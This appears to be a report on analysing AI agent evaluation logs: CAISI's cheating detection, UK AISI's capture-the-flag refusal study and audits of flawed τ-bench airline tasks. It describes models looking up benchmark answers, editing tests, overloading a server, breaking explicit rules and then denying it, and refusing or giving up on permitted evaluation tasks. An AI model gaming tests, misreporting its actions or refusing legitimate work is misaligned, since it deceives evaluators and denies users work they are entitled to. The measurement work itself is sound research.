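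CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it had three language models review each one, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). The models received a list of known forms of cheating with examples, the score, and information about the intended solution, such as the human repair. Each model gave a confidence from 1 to 10 and pointed to the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every successful case. The human check removes false alarms but cannot recover cases the models missed, so the shares are lower bounds.

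Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Some agents edited the SWE-bench tests, which had no effect because the benchmark restores the tests before grading. These attempts can't be detected from the pass rate.

CAISI had left internet access on for SWE-bench so that agents could install software. It had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they ran the benchmark offline. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI's coding tests now run fully offline, while its cybersecurity tests let agents install software and access a list of approved sites.

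### Leaked examples and a public answer key

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. For τ-bench, the customer-service test, they used a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository that puts worked examples into the model's prompt. The file of examples turned out to contain cases from the test itself.

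The researchers found the leak when they had a language model search the transcripts, after they had spent about $1,000 on the runs. They discarded every result from that scaffold. HAL does not estimate how much the leak raised scores, and a model could well have passed many of the tasks without it. The examples were in a file before the first run, so comparing that file's text with the test cases would probably have caught the problem at almost no cost.

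HAL also found eight cases in which web agents came across the correct answer to a task from AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web. The answers were on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, or in research papers. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was looking for the closest late-night restaurant to a park in Connecticut. It found its exact question in a dataset, with the answer "McDonald's", and noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems. It then searched for the restaurant's location and hours to confirm the answer.

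In another run, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a summary of a paper but submitted an empty answer. A scanner that flags every visit to a page containing the answer would count both runs, though only the first could have benefited. Eight cases are few among thousands of runs, but the effect can be much larger elsewhere. CAISI's *Background* cites Scale AI's finding that models were looking up benchmark answers and that performance fell by about 15% after the company blocked access to Hugging Face.

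### Three meanings of an unearned pass

An agent that passes after finding the answer may have used a leak unknowingly, taken a shortcut its instructions allowed, or deliberately broken its instructions. All three make the score too high, but they show different things about the model and often require the evaluator to fix different things.

| Meaning | Evidence in the transcript | Example |
|---|---|---|
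| Leak used unknowingly | The answer is in material the harness supplied, and the agent neither searched for it nor remarked on it | The τ-bench examples in HAL |
| Shortcut the instructions allowed | The agent took a step to obtain the answer or satisfy the scorer, and no instruction ruled that step out | GPT-5 finding Cybench walkthroughs |
| Deliberate breach | An instruction ruled the step out, and the agent's messages or actions show that it understood this | A model that considers whether a step would be cheating, then takes it |

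Most of CAISI's cases seem to be shortcuts that the prompts allowed. Its Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up answers, and its CVE-Bench prompt did not require agents to use the specified flaw. CAISI has since added a rule that causing the effect without using that flaw counts as a failure. A model that overloads the server now, as GPT-4o did, breaks an instruction that GPT-4o was not given.

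An evaluator therefore has to read the exact instructions the agent received, though even these can mislead. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt limited agents to the information and files provided, which ruled out downloading the target program's source code. CAISI considers such downloads reasonable because human security researchers do the same, but a reviewer who applied the prompt strictly would have flagged them. CAISI's reviewers raised fewer false alarms after it clarified its rules.

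A single run can also move between categories. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The bug didn't occur in the container's newer copy of jq, so the agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. The agent came across the clue by accident but then chose to search for the fix.

Showing that an agent broke a rule is much easier than showing that it did so deliberately. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined cybersecurity tests with explicit rules and found that every model tried to cheat. Some considered in their written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, then took it, which is about the clearest evidence of intent available. But the models often wrote nothing about the step. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time,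 in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. So if a model wrote nothing about a breach, that doesn't show the breach was innocent, and a later denial is weak evidence that it was.

AISI's cheating rates are not comparable with CAISI's, because AISI counts attempts while CAISI's figure covers only successes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, compared with the 0.3% that CAISI reports for Cybench. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing its capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in those results.

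Evaluators can get clearer evidence by designing tests to detect shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places the solution in a hidden folder, monitors whether the agent opens it, and varies how explicitly the prompt warns against such shortcuts. If an agent opens the folder despite a specific prohibition, the test records the breach regardless of what the agent wrote. In another approach, which CAISI also cites, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no agent could solve honestly, so every pass is unearned.

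### Does any success show ability?

According to CAISI, the validity of a measurement depends on what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a rule. A pass supports a conclusion about real use only if the agent could have succeeded in the same way in the situation the test represents. This holds even though finding a fix in a project's history takes skill, and a programmer would waste time rewriting one that already existed.

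SWE-bench represents a maintainer with an unsolved bug. In that situation, nobody has written the fix yet, so an agent that relies on finding it in a later commit would fail. An agent that relies on the τ-bench examples would also fail, because an airline has no record of how to handle conversations that have not happened yet.

The objection is stronger for AssistantBench, where the task is to find answers on the web. But an answer key exists only because somebody built the benchmark, so there would be none to find for a user's new question. For CVE-Bench, the objection is partly right. GPT-4o showed that it could take a server offline, which may matter to someone assessing risk, but not that it could exploit the specified flaw.

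The objection is valid against some repairs. Jain's strict harness removes a project's earlier history along with the later commits, but a maintainer can read that earlier history, which often explains why the code is as it is. Part of the drop in scores under this harness could come from withholding history the agent would have in real work. *Claw-SWE-Bench* removes only what came after the starting point, which is closer to the maintainer's position.

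## What 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts showed beyond the pass rate

CAISI gave its reviewers a list of known ways to cheat. An evaluator who does not yet know what has gone wrong needs a broader method. In October 2025, UK AISI published Wynne and Ududec's case study of such a method. It covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 tasks ten times.

The tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent must break into a system or take a program apart to find a hidden string of text, the flag. They range from novice to expert level. All nine models used the same ReAct scaffold, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It gave them five tools: a command line (bash), Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs, and a submit tool that checks whether a proposed flag is right. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag,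 filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. There was no limit on wrong submissions.

UK AISI calls the models A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. The letters stand for two unnamed developers, and higher numbers mark later releases. The models came out between February 2024 and May 2025, so the rates at which they refused or gave up describe older models. The checks work on transcripts from any model.

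Nothing in the scores alone suggested a problem. UK AISI counted a task as solved if a model succeeded in at least one of its ten attempts, and the share of solved tasks rose steadily with release date. The newest model from each developer solved 55%, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

### Reading a sample of failures

The researchers began by reading failed runs from ten tasks, looking for bugs and for signs that a model was performing below its ability. B4 and B5 refused some tasks outright, which the study calls a hard refusal. In what it calls a soft refusal, A1, B2 and B3 worked for a while, then stopped and declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for somebody else to follow. Other models had different weaknesses. For example, A4 kept switching between approaches, and B1 got stuck repeating itself.

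In one soft refusal, A1 addressed the user as "My dearest friend" and explained at length that it could not continue without the program files. The study treats this as resignation, but the files could also have been missing because of a fault in the container. All nine models attempted every task, so a reader could check whether any of the others had opened the same files.

This reading turned up suspected problems but no reliable estimates of how common they were. UK AISI acknowledges that the reading was informal, with no standard way to record what each transcript contained and no sampling plan that would put limits on how common a problem was. A fairly small random sample can provide such limits. If 5% of all runs contained a refusal, for example, the chance of finding none in 60 randomly chosen runs would be less than 5%.

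### Measuring the shape of the transcripts

The next step was to calculate simple statistics for the whole set. This takes almost no extra work, because the harness already records every message and tool call.

| Measure | Normal value | What an abnormal value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per transcript | 100 to 800 for most runs, and often under 100 for solved ones | Many runs of nearly the same length: a loop that only a limit ended. Very short runs: an instant refusal, a lucky guess or a broken grader |
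| Share of the model's messages with a tool call | Close to 100% | A low share: the model has stopped working, or the tools are badly configured |
| Calls per tool | Mostly bash or Python, with few submissions | Mostly submissions: guessing or refusing. No calls to one tool: that tool may be broken |
| Use of reasoning | Frequent, if the evaluator has set it to "high" | Hardly any: the setting may not have reached the model |
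| Keyword search for refusals | Few or no matches | Matches in many transcripts: refusals, if a reader confirms them |

The normal lengths apply only to these tasks and this scaffold, so another evaluator would have to work out their own.

UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents that, by default, the scaffold responds to a message without a tool call by asking the model to carry on or submit. A model that has given up therefore collects more and more of these requests, and its share of messages with a tool call falls. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and the AI Security Institute's shorter summary of the study reports two agents below 50%. The extra messages also filled up the context window, which may have made the models perform worse. UK AISI suggests that different prompts might have raised the tool-call rates, but the study did not test this.

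Message length gave further evidence of soft refusals. The median message from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. These three models' messages tended to get longer as a run went on, and the long ones coincided with gaps in tool use. Unusual length is not always a problem, since more than 75% of B5's messages contained no commentary and B5 was one of the two models that solved the most tasks.

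The researchers set reasoning to "high" for every model that supported it, with up to 4,096 tokens per message. B4 and B5 used about as many tokens for reasoning as for their output, but A3 and A4 used very few reasoning tokens. The setting may not have taken effect, or the models may have treated the tasks as not needing long reasoning. The transcripts don't show which, but sending the same models a hard question outside the scaffold, with the same setting, might.

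### How B4 made 60,000 submissions

The most serious fault first showed up in the transcript lengths. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long. Real attempts at 71 different puzzles should vary in length, so the researchers checked these transcripts and found that 95% of the model's messages were variations on an apology for being unable to comply.

B4 usually sent this apology through the submit tool, as if it were a flag. The tool rejected it, the harness told B4 that the submission was wrong, and B4 apologised again. Submissions were unlimited, so this continued until the run hit its token or context limit. Each round added about the same amount of text, which probably explains why so many runs ended at a similar length.

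B4 called the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The long runs can account for nearly all of these calls. If each round added three messages (the submission, the tool's reply and the harness's prompt), an 800-message run could contain about 267 rounds. The long runs made up 30% of attempts, or 213 runs, which gives about 57,000 rounds. UK AISI doesn't publish this breakdown, but the estimate fits its description of the scaffold.

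B4's tool-call rate looked fine because a refusal sent through a tool still counts as a tool call. An evaluator who checked only that rate would have suspected problems with B1, B2 and B3 but not B4. B4's problem was obvious from the number of calls to each tool.

Some automatic refusal checks would have missed it too. Inspect can retry refused requests, but only when the model's output ends with a "content filter" signal, which a refusal typed into the submit tool would not normally produce. In *Beyond Success Rate*, a comparison of the cost and success of cybersecurity agents, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) searched for typical refusal phrases, but only in messages without a tool call. That search would have skipped most of B4's apologies.

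B4's first apology would have ended the run and left an unusually short transcript under a one-submission limit, which is the default for Inspect's ReAct agent. Kirgis and colleagues describe the hard refusals in this study as ending the evaluation abruptly, although B4's produced some of its longest runs. Evaluators therefore need to look at both very short and very long transcripts.

None of this is visible in the pass rate. An apology and a wrong guess both count as failures, so B4 looks like a model that couldn't solve the puzzles.

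How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks, which the study does not report. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt it doesn't refuse. With ten attempts per task and no refusals, it should solve about 89% of the tasks at least once. Now suppose it refuses 30% of its attempts. If it refuses three attempts at every task, its score falls to 79%, but if it refuses all ten attempts at 30% of the tasks, its score falls to about 62%.

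There is some evidence that B4's refusals were common on the hardest tasks. The researchers plotted one failed attempt by each model at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and B4 hardly used bash or Python on seven of them. But since the other eight models never solved these tasks either, B4 might well have failed them even if it had tried. UK AISI says that B4 "may have achieved a much higher pass rate" without the refusals, but that it can't tell from its data whether it would have.

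### Checks that found nothing wrong

Every transcript contained at least two messages from the model. A solved run with fewer would have meant that the agent guessed the flag immediately or that the grader was broken. The result rules out a grader that accepts any first submission, but not one that sometimes accepts a wrong flag later in a run.

Every model called each of the five tools at least once, so no tool was completely unavailable to any of them. The researchers also checked the log of tool calls that the scaffold had failed to parse and found a negligible number. Parsing failures therefore can't explain the low tool-call rates of B1, B2 and B3, unless the scaffold didn't recognise some attempted calls as calls at all.

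The targeted searches that followed covered refusals, resignation and odd behaviour, but not truncated tool output. Reviewers in a joint exercise by several government institutes did look for truncated output in cybersecurity transcripts, along with malformed tool calls, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

### Searching the text

Once the researchers knew what the refusals looked like, they searched the transcripts for the wording. The phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and 31% of B5's transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. The institute's shorter summary omits B4's 30% and attributes the 10% and 31% to two different agents, but the full study's figure for B4 is consistent with the transcript lengths.

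That agreement also suggests that B4 usually either refused throughout a run or not at all. A keyword search counts a transcript even if the model apologises once and then gets to work. If B4 had often done that, the search would have matched many more transcripts than the 30% that were unusually long. However, the study does not confirm that the two measures picked out the same transcripts.

Keyword matches need checking. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, searched 650 cybersecurity runs for refusal phrases and found 21 matches in 14 runs. They could not confirm any in text the model addressed to the user, and such phrases can also occur in a model's private reasoning. In nine cases, the software that prepared the excerpts had cut out the matching passage, so they could not tell which kind of text it came from. They also warn against treating an early finish or a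 missing submission as a refusal.

Models word soft refusals in many ways, so searching for a fixed phrase is of little use. UK AISI instead had GPT-4.1 read one message at a time and decide whether it contained a given statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided", or an equivalent. The researchers had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but the results were less reliable. In runs by B1, B2 and B3, between 20% and 60% of messages said that the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do.

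A4 and B5 triggered the scanners very rarely, although the keyword search found refusals in 10% of B5's transcripts. Both B5 results can be correct because the scanners covered only a small sample. If one run in ten contains a refusal, ten random runs will contain none about 35% of the time. The scan results are also given as a share of messages, so a single refusal among hundreds barely changes them.

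Cost is one reason to use a sample. Scanning ten failed runs from each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement. The full set is 71 times as large, so scanning all of it would cost at most about £2,100 per statement, and probably less because solved runs are shorter. A keyword search can cover the full set for almost nothing.

UK AISI lists the small sample as a limitation of the study. The researchers also checked only some of the scanner's labels by hand and did not measure its error rate, which would require a systematic comparison with human readers. The scanner's input excluded tool calls and hidden reasoning, so it could have missed a model that decided in its reasoning to stop trying. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a later guide, uses refusals to show how to turn a broad question into specific signals to search for. UK AISI has since released Transect,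 an open-source tool for following an agent's work and checking an interpretation of it against the transcript.

### When a refusal is an artifact

Whether a refusal is an artifact depends on what the test is meant to measure, as with memory and time limits. In a test of the model's ability, a refusal is an artifact. This matters for risk assessment because someone may get around the refusal, for instance by rewording the request. In a test of what an ordinary user gets, a refusal is a true result, and in a test of the model's safeguards it may be the desired one.

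The same problem is more extreme in newer models. Kassianik and colleagues ran several models from 2026 on the 39 puzzles of Cybench, three times each. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 runs before making any tool calls and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 and scored 9.4%. The two models averaged 0.0 and 1.4 tool calls per run, an obvious warning sign because the older GPT-5.5 averaged 20.6.

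OpenAI then verified the researchers' account, which can affect what its models refuse to do, and the researchers reran the three GPT-5.6 models. The first three columns below come from the runs before verification, and the third shows what the score would have been if every refused run had passed.

| Model | Score with refusals as failures | Refused runs | Score if all refused runs had passed | Score after verification |
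|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | 88.0% | 72.6% |

The two scores before verification give a lower and an upper limit for what the model would have scored without refusing. For Sol, these limits are so far apart that the original test was almost useless for measuring its ability. Leaving out the refused runs would not have helped, because Sol passed all 11 of the others and would have scored 100%, well above the 87.2% it reached later. The runs a model doesn't refuse are not a random sample and may well be the easier ones.

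Kassianik and colleagues caution that the verification was not a controlled experiment, because the date and possibly the provider's systems had also changed. Luna's later score is below its lower limit. Fewer refusals can't explain that, but chance could. On a separate test of investigating attacks, all three models scored lower after verification. Still, Sol had refused nine runs in ten, so its rise from 9.4% to 87.2% is hard to explain without the refusals.

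The 9.4% is what someone with an unverified account would have got from Sol on these puzzles, and the 87.2% is much closer to what the model can do.

A model that refuses a task would not necessarily have passed it otherwise. Zabihi and Pelaseyed compared two open-weight models with "abliterated" versions, which other developers had modified and marketed as refusing less. In four comparisons on two cybersecurity benchmarks, only one modified version did clearly better, with 36 successes in 120 tasks against 22 for the original. Even there, they found no link in the transcripts between the gain and fewer refusals. The original models may have refused very little in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about a model like B4.

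UK AISI recommends publishing the results of such checks alongside the scores. For refusals, reporting the share of refused runs next to the average pass rate would be enough, because readers could then calculate both limits. Since at least 30% of B4's attempts were refused, its limits would be at least 30 percentage points apart.

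## An airline customer-service test in which half the tasks were flawed

In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, an agent could follow its instructions correctly and still fail because the answer key was wrong. Kirgis and colleagues audited the benchmark's 50 airline tasks and found flaws in 25 of them.

### A simulated customer and one right outcome

In the airline test from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent has access to a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of the agent's 13 tools change the database, for example by cancelling a reservation. The other seven look things up, do calculations or transfer the customer to a human.

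A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent cannot see, give it a name, a request and some preferences. It receives the agent's messages but not the agent's tool calls, and the customer's wording varies from run to run.

The agent also receives a written policy. For example, it must not change the flights on a basic-economy booking. It may change the flights on other bookings if the origin and destination stay the same. The tools enforce some of these rules, and the agent is responsible for following the rest.

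Each task has a reference set of actions, the changes a correct agent would make. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one those actions would produce, and checks that the agent gave the customer any required facts, such as a price. This method works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues tested the customer's instructions on an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and reworded them until they saw no ambiguity.

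### Passing every time

The same paper introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The metric suits customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. UK AISI's cybersecurity score was far more lenient, since one success in ten attempts was enough.

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

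pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An invented test with three tasks and five runs of each shows how the result depends on k.

| Task | Successes in 5 runs | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

For task B, both runs succeed in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 0.6. The only set of five runs includes a failure, so pass^5 is zero.

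The audit covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used pass^5. Its companion study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), ran every task five times. With five runs per task, pass^5 is the share of tasks that an agent passed every time.

This measure magnifies the effect of faults in the test. Suppose an unclear instruction makes the simulated customer deviate from the task in 20% of runs. An otherwise perfect agent would pass 80% of attempts on average but have only a 33% chance (0.8^5) of passing all five attempts.

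### Two warning signs

Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents. With 13 agents and five runs each, that means at most 3 successes in 65 runs. Such a task may be broken or just hard. Yao and colleagues had screened the benchmark's retail tasks in a similar way, running each one more than 40 times and checking those with few or no successes.

The other sign was that stronger models failed a task relatively more often than weaker ones. Difficulty alone does not explain this, since stronger models should do better on a hard task.

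*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a successor that kept the airline tasks. A customer with a round trip between Detroit and New York's LaGuardia airport wants to fly to Kennedy airport instead. The policy forbids changing a destination, but the answer key requires changing the flights. Whoever wrote the key may have considered New York the destination. In three of its four runs, GPT-5 declined to change the booking and made a separate one instead. It failed all four runs. Mistral Large 3 changed the flights and passed three of its four runs.

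On the seven tasks that Cao considers ambiguous, GPT-5 passed 9 of 28 runs, Mistral Large 3 passed 10 and Kimi K2 Thinking passed 12. With so few runs, the reversed order could easily be chance. GPT-5's drop from 64.5% on the other tasks to 32.1% on these is harder to attribute to chance, though seven tasks are a small sample.

### How the audit found 25 flawed tasks

Kirgis and colleagues used the two signs to write and refine a rubric for judging transcripts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied the rubric to failed runs, using the full transcript, the policy and the answer key. If the agent had clearly broken a rule or ignored a core request from the customer, the judge model attributed the failure to the agent. Otherwise, the judge model looked for a fault in the test.

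The two models flagged 35 and 33 tasks. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand and counted 25 as flawed.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key cancels a basic-economy booking that meets none of the conditions for cancellation |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instructions do not specify which |
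| The database or the grading is wrong | 8 | A date of birth in the answer key differs from the one the tool returns |

The 13 models averaged a pass^5 of 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. Kapoor and colleagues discarded results from another τ-bench scaffold because of leaked examples. That leak did not affect these runs, which all used a simple tool-calling scaffold.

### Why the score had to rise

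On average, agents passed 10.4 of the 50 tasks every time (20.8%), and 10.0 of the 25 tasks left after removing the flawed ones (40.0%). The 25 flawed tasks therefore contributed only 0.4 of a task, a pass^5 of 1.6%. Removing them nearly doubled the average score because it halved the number of tasks but hardly changed the number passed.

If the flawed tasks had contributed nothing to the score, removing them would have raised it to 41.6%, so the reported rise is almost the largest possible. Removing the 25 hardest tasks from a test without flaws could have a similar effect, so the doubling is not evidence that the tasks were flawed.

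The audit's method was also biased toward flagging tasks that agents failed. The researchers developed the rubric from tasks with very low success rates. Under that rubric, the judges dismissed every run that had passed, so they could not have flagged a task that all agents always passed.

Scores for single attempts show a smaller effect. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for all 50 airline tasks lists 13 agents, which passed 44.4% of their attempts on average. Princeton HAL also lists results for the 26 tasks that remain after removing 24 that an earlier audit had found faulty. The average on those 26 tasks is 62.0%, about 40% higher in relative terms.

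These averages imply that agents passed the 24 removed tasks in about 25% of attempts. Several of those tasks must have had success rates well above the 5% threshold, so an evaluator who inspected only tasks with very low success rates would have missed them.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency with a score that is 1 if an agent passes all or none of its attempts at a task and close to 0 if it passes about half. The 13 agents average 0.52 on both versions of the test, so they were no more erratic on the faulty tasks overall. Cao, however, found that results on the seven ambiguous tasks varied 1.6 times as much from run to run as results on the others. Both findings can be right, because an agent may pass an ambiguous task on one run and fail it on another, while a correct agent can fail a task with a wrong answer key every time.

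### Evidence that does not depend on low scores

The earlier audit is the best evidence that the tasks were flawed. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 50 tasks by hand, regardless of success rate, and listed corrections to 24 of them. Kirgis and colleagues learned of this work only after finishing their own.

The audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, with 20 flagged in both and 21 in neither. Two unrelated lists of these lengths would share about 12 tasks, and the chance of sharing 20 or more is below 1 in 100,000. Reviewers could still have flagged the same tasks because they were complicated rather than faulty. At least one correction should not affect any grade, because it only removes flight searches and a calculation from the answer key, which do not change the database.

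The benchmark's maintainers have also revised it. Their new version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, according to Cao. It came out in March 2026, and the maintainers now mark the original as outdated, as systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* notes. The revision is strong evidence that faults were widespread, but it isn't entirely independent evidence, because Cuadron and colleagues had already published their list.

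Cao's own evidence comes from checking each clause of the airline policy, before looking at any run, for situations it did not cover, unclear limits, conflicts with other clauses and unstated assumptions. Cao found 15 ambiguities, five of which affected seven existing tasks. All seven are among the 29 tasks that the maintainers changed. If the maintainers had picked 29 tasks at random, the chance of including all seven would be 1.6%. But Cao used agents' failures to decide which tasks an ambiguity affected, so this list has some selection bias too.

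The reviewers often agree that a task is faulty without agreeing on the right answer. In one type of task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but wants to keep the booking. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", but the answer key includes a certificate anyway.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer key so that the agent should give nothing. *PolicyBank* (2026) treats the policy as the mistake, on the grounds that the delay is just as inconvenient for a customer who keeps the booking. Cao considers both readings defensible. In Cao's runs, agents passed only one of 24 attempts at two tasks of this type. Whichever reading is right, the written policy gives an agent good reason to withhold the certificate, so it is unfair to fail the agent for doing so.

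### Repairing tasks instead of removing them

Cuadron and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks and kept all 50, which avoids the problem of dropping the ones agents fail. Single-attempt scores rose for all three models they tested:

| Model | Original 50 tasks | Repaired 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

Repairing the faulty tasks raised scores by an average of 21 points, compared with 18 points for removing them in Princeton HAL's figures. The two comparisons use different models, but they suggest that the repaired tasks were not much harder than the others. If they had been, repairing them would have raised scores far less than removing them did.

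Some of this gain may come from easier tasks. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked detail, and they expanded instructions as well as correcting answer keys. Some of their corrections are also debatable. In one task, the customer claims that somebody already approved a cancellation by phone, and under the new key, the agent should cancel the booking. An airline might well prefer an agent that checks such a claim.

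The abstract of the paper by Kirgis and colleagues describes pass^5 as under-elicited by nearly 50%, meaning that the agents scored only about half of what they were capable of. This is true if agents would pass repaired versions of the 25 flawed tasks as reliably as they pass the sound ones. If their pass^5 on the repaired tasks were 20%, the score for all 50 would be 30%. The single-attempt results suggest that the score would probably be closer to 40% than to 20.8%, but only repeated runs on repaired tasks can determine it.

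The 40% may also be too high, because the audit checked only for false failures. The do-nothing agent that Zhu and colleagues tested passes the same 38% of the original airline tasks every time, so its pass^5 is also 38%, above the 20.8% average of the 13 models. Some of the tasks it passes may be among the 25 that the audit kept. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of 150 failed runs on other benchmarks, acknowledges the same limit, since a sample of failures cannot show how many successes are false.

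### Four principles for log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for log analysis and illustrate them with their airline audit, which follows some of the principles more closely than others.

Evaluators should first decide what they want to establish: whether a score reflects an agent's ability (internal validity), whether that ability carries over to real use (external validity) or whether the agent does anything dangerous. The aim determines how much evidence they need. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. Because such cases are rare, people can easily weed out false alarms, so the search should above all avoid missing any. Estimating how much a behaviour affects the score requires attention to both missed cases and false alarms.

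The next principle is to confirm that the log contains the information needed to answer the question. For example, a judge cannot decide whether an answer key is wrong without seeing the policy. Arjmandi's archive did not meet this requirement because its tool output had been shortened.

Evaluators should turn a general question into a rubric and compare the rubric's results with human judgements, preferably on transcripts they did not use to write it. The airline researchers developed their rubric on the same 50 tasks they then judged. This matters less than it would in a fully automatic audit, because they also checked the tasks by hand. But they already had the judges' verdicts, which could have influenced their manual checks.

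The last principle is to measure how a label relates to the outcome, starting with how common the label is among passed and failed runs. The relationship can then be expressed as a risk ratio, which is 0.5 if agents pass 30% of the runs with some behaviour and 60% of those without it. The airline rubric cannot be used for this comparison because its first step excludes every passed run.

### Objections to reading logs

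Kirgis and colleagues also answer the objection that a well-built benchmark would make log analysis unnecessary. They reply that even careful designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. This reply is convincing for agents that search a project's history for the fix, but less so for τ-bench, where many of the faults were visible before any agent ran. A short program could have compared the dates of birth in the answer keys with those in the database, and Cao found the ambiguities by reading the policy.

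But better design and log analysis work best together. Runs showed which of Cao's 15 ambiguities affected current tasks. Yao and colleagues had read transcripts while writing their tasks, but their GPT-4 Turbo agent passed only 32.4% of the airline attempts. When an agent often fails through its own mistakes, a faulty answer key is hard to notice, so designers need to read transcripts again as models improve.

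According to Cao, the τ³-bench revision changed customers' instructions and answer keys but not the policy, which still contains an unclear clause. Two tasks that depend on that clause now have opposite answers, and it could cause trouble again in any new task. Other benchmarks have similar faults. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits nine tests of decisions based on written policies and describes a tax test whose reference program omits a required minimum of zero, so an answer that follows the written rule can be marked wrong.

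Evaluators should care how an agent succeeds, because a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success may not carry over if conditions change slightly. Kirgis and colleagues make this argument in reply to another objection, that only outcomes matter. τ-bench strengthens their argument. In tasks where the answer key requires cancelling a booking that the policy says must not be cancelled, an agent can pass only by breaking rules it would have to follow at a real airline.

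Failures can also differ in ways that pass^5 does not capture. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. A language model judged how often each agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal. A separate test of resistance to pressure would probably measure this better, since 13 tasks are few, but reading the logs gave the researchers a reason to want such a test.

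The remaining objection is that language models that judge logs share the faults of other automatic graders and are expensive to run on long transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a specific behaviour in a transcript is easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than doing additional runs.

The part about cost holds for this audit, because more runs with the same answer key would have measured the 20.8% more precisely without revealing that the key was wrong. The part about accuracy holds only with human checking. If the researchers had removed every task that GPT-5 flagged, they would have kept 15 tasks instead of 25. Checking 50 tasks by hand is manageable, but checking thousands of different transcripts is not, so larger studies depend much more on how accurate the judges are.

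## Automated scanners compared with human readers

A scanner is an automated check that searches transcripts for a text pattern or has a language model read them. Evaluators can measure its accuracy by comparing its results with the judgments of careful human readers.

### Building a refusal scanner

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* explains how to build a scanner and works through one example. The researchers ran agents on Cybench's hacking puzzles and got unexpectedly low scores, so they wanted to know whether something other than ability was responsible.

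The researchers first collected the transcripts in a database and removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models. That filter suits a search for refusals, but a search for harness faults would need the incomplete runs, which are among the most likely to contain them.

Next they read some of the low-scoring runs. In several, the agent declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so they narrowed their question to whether the agent had refused. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others worded differently.

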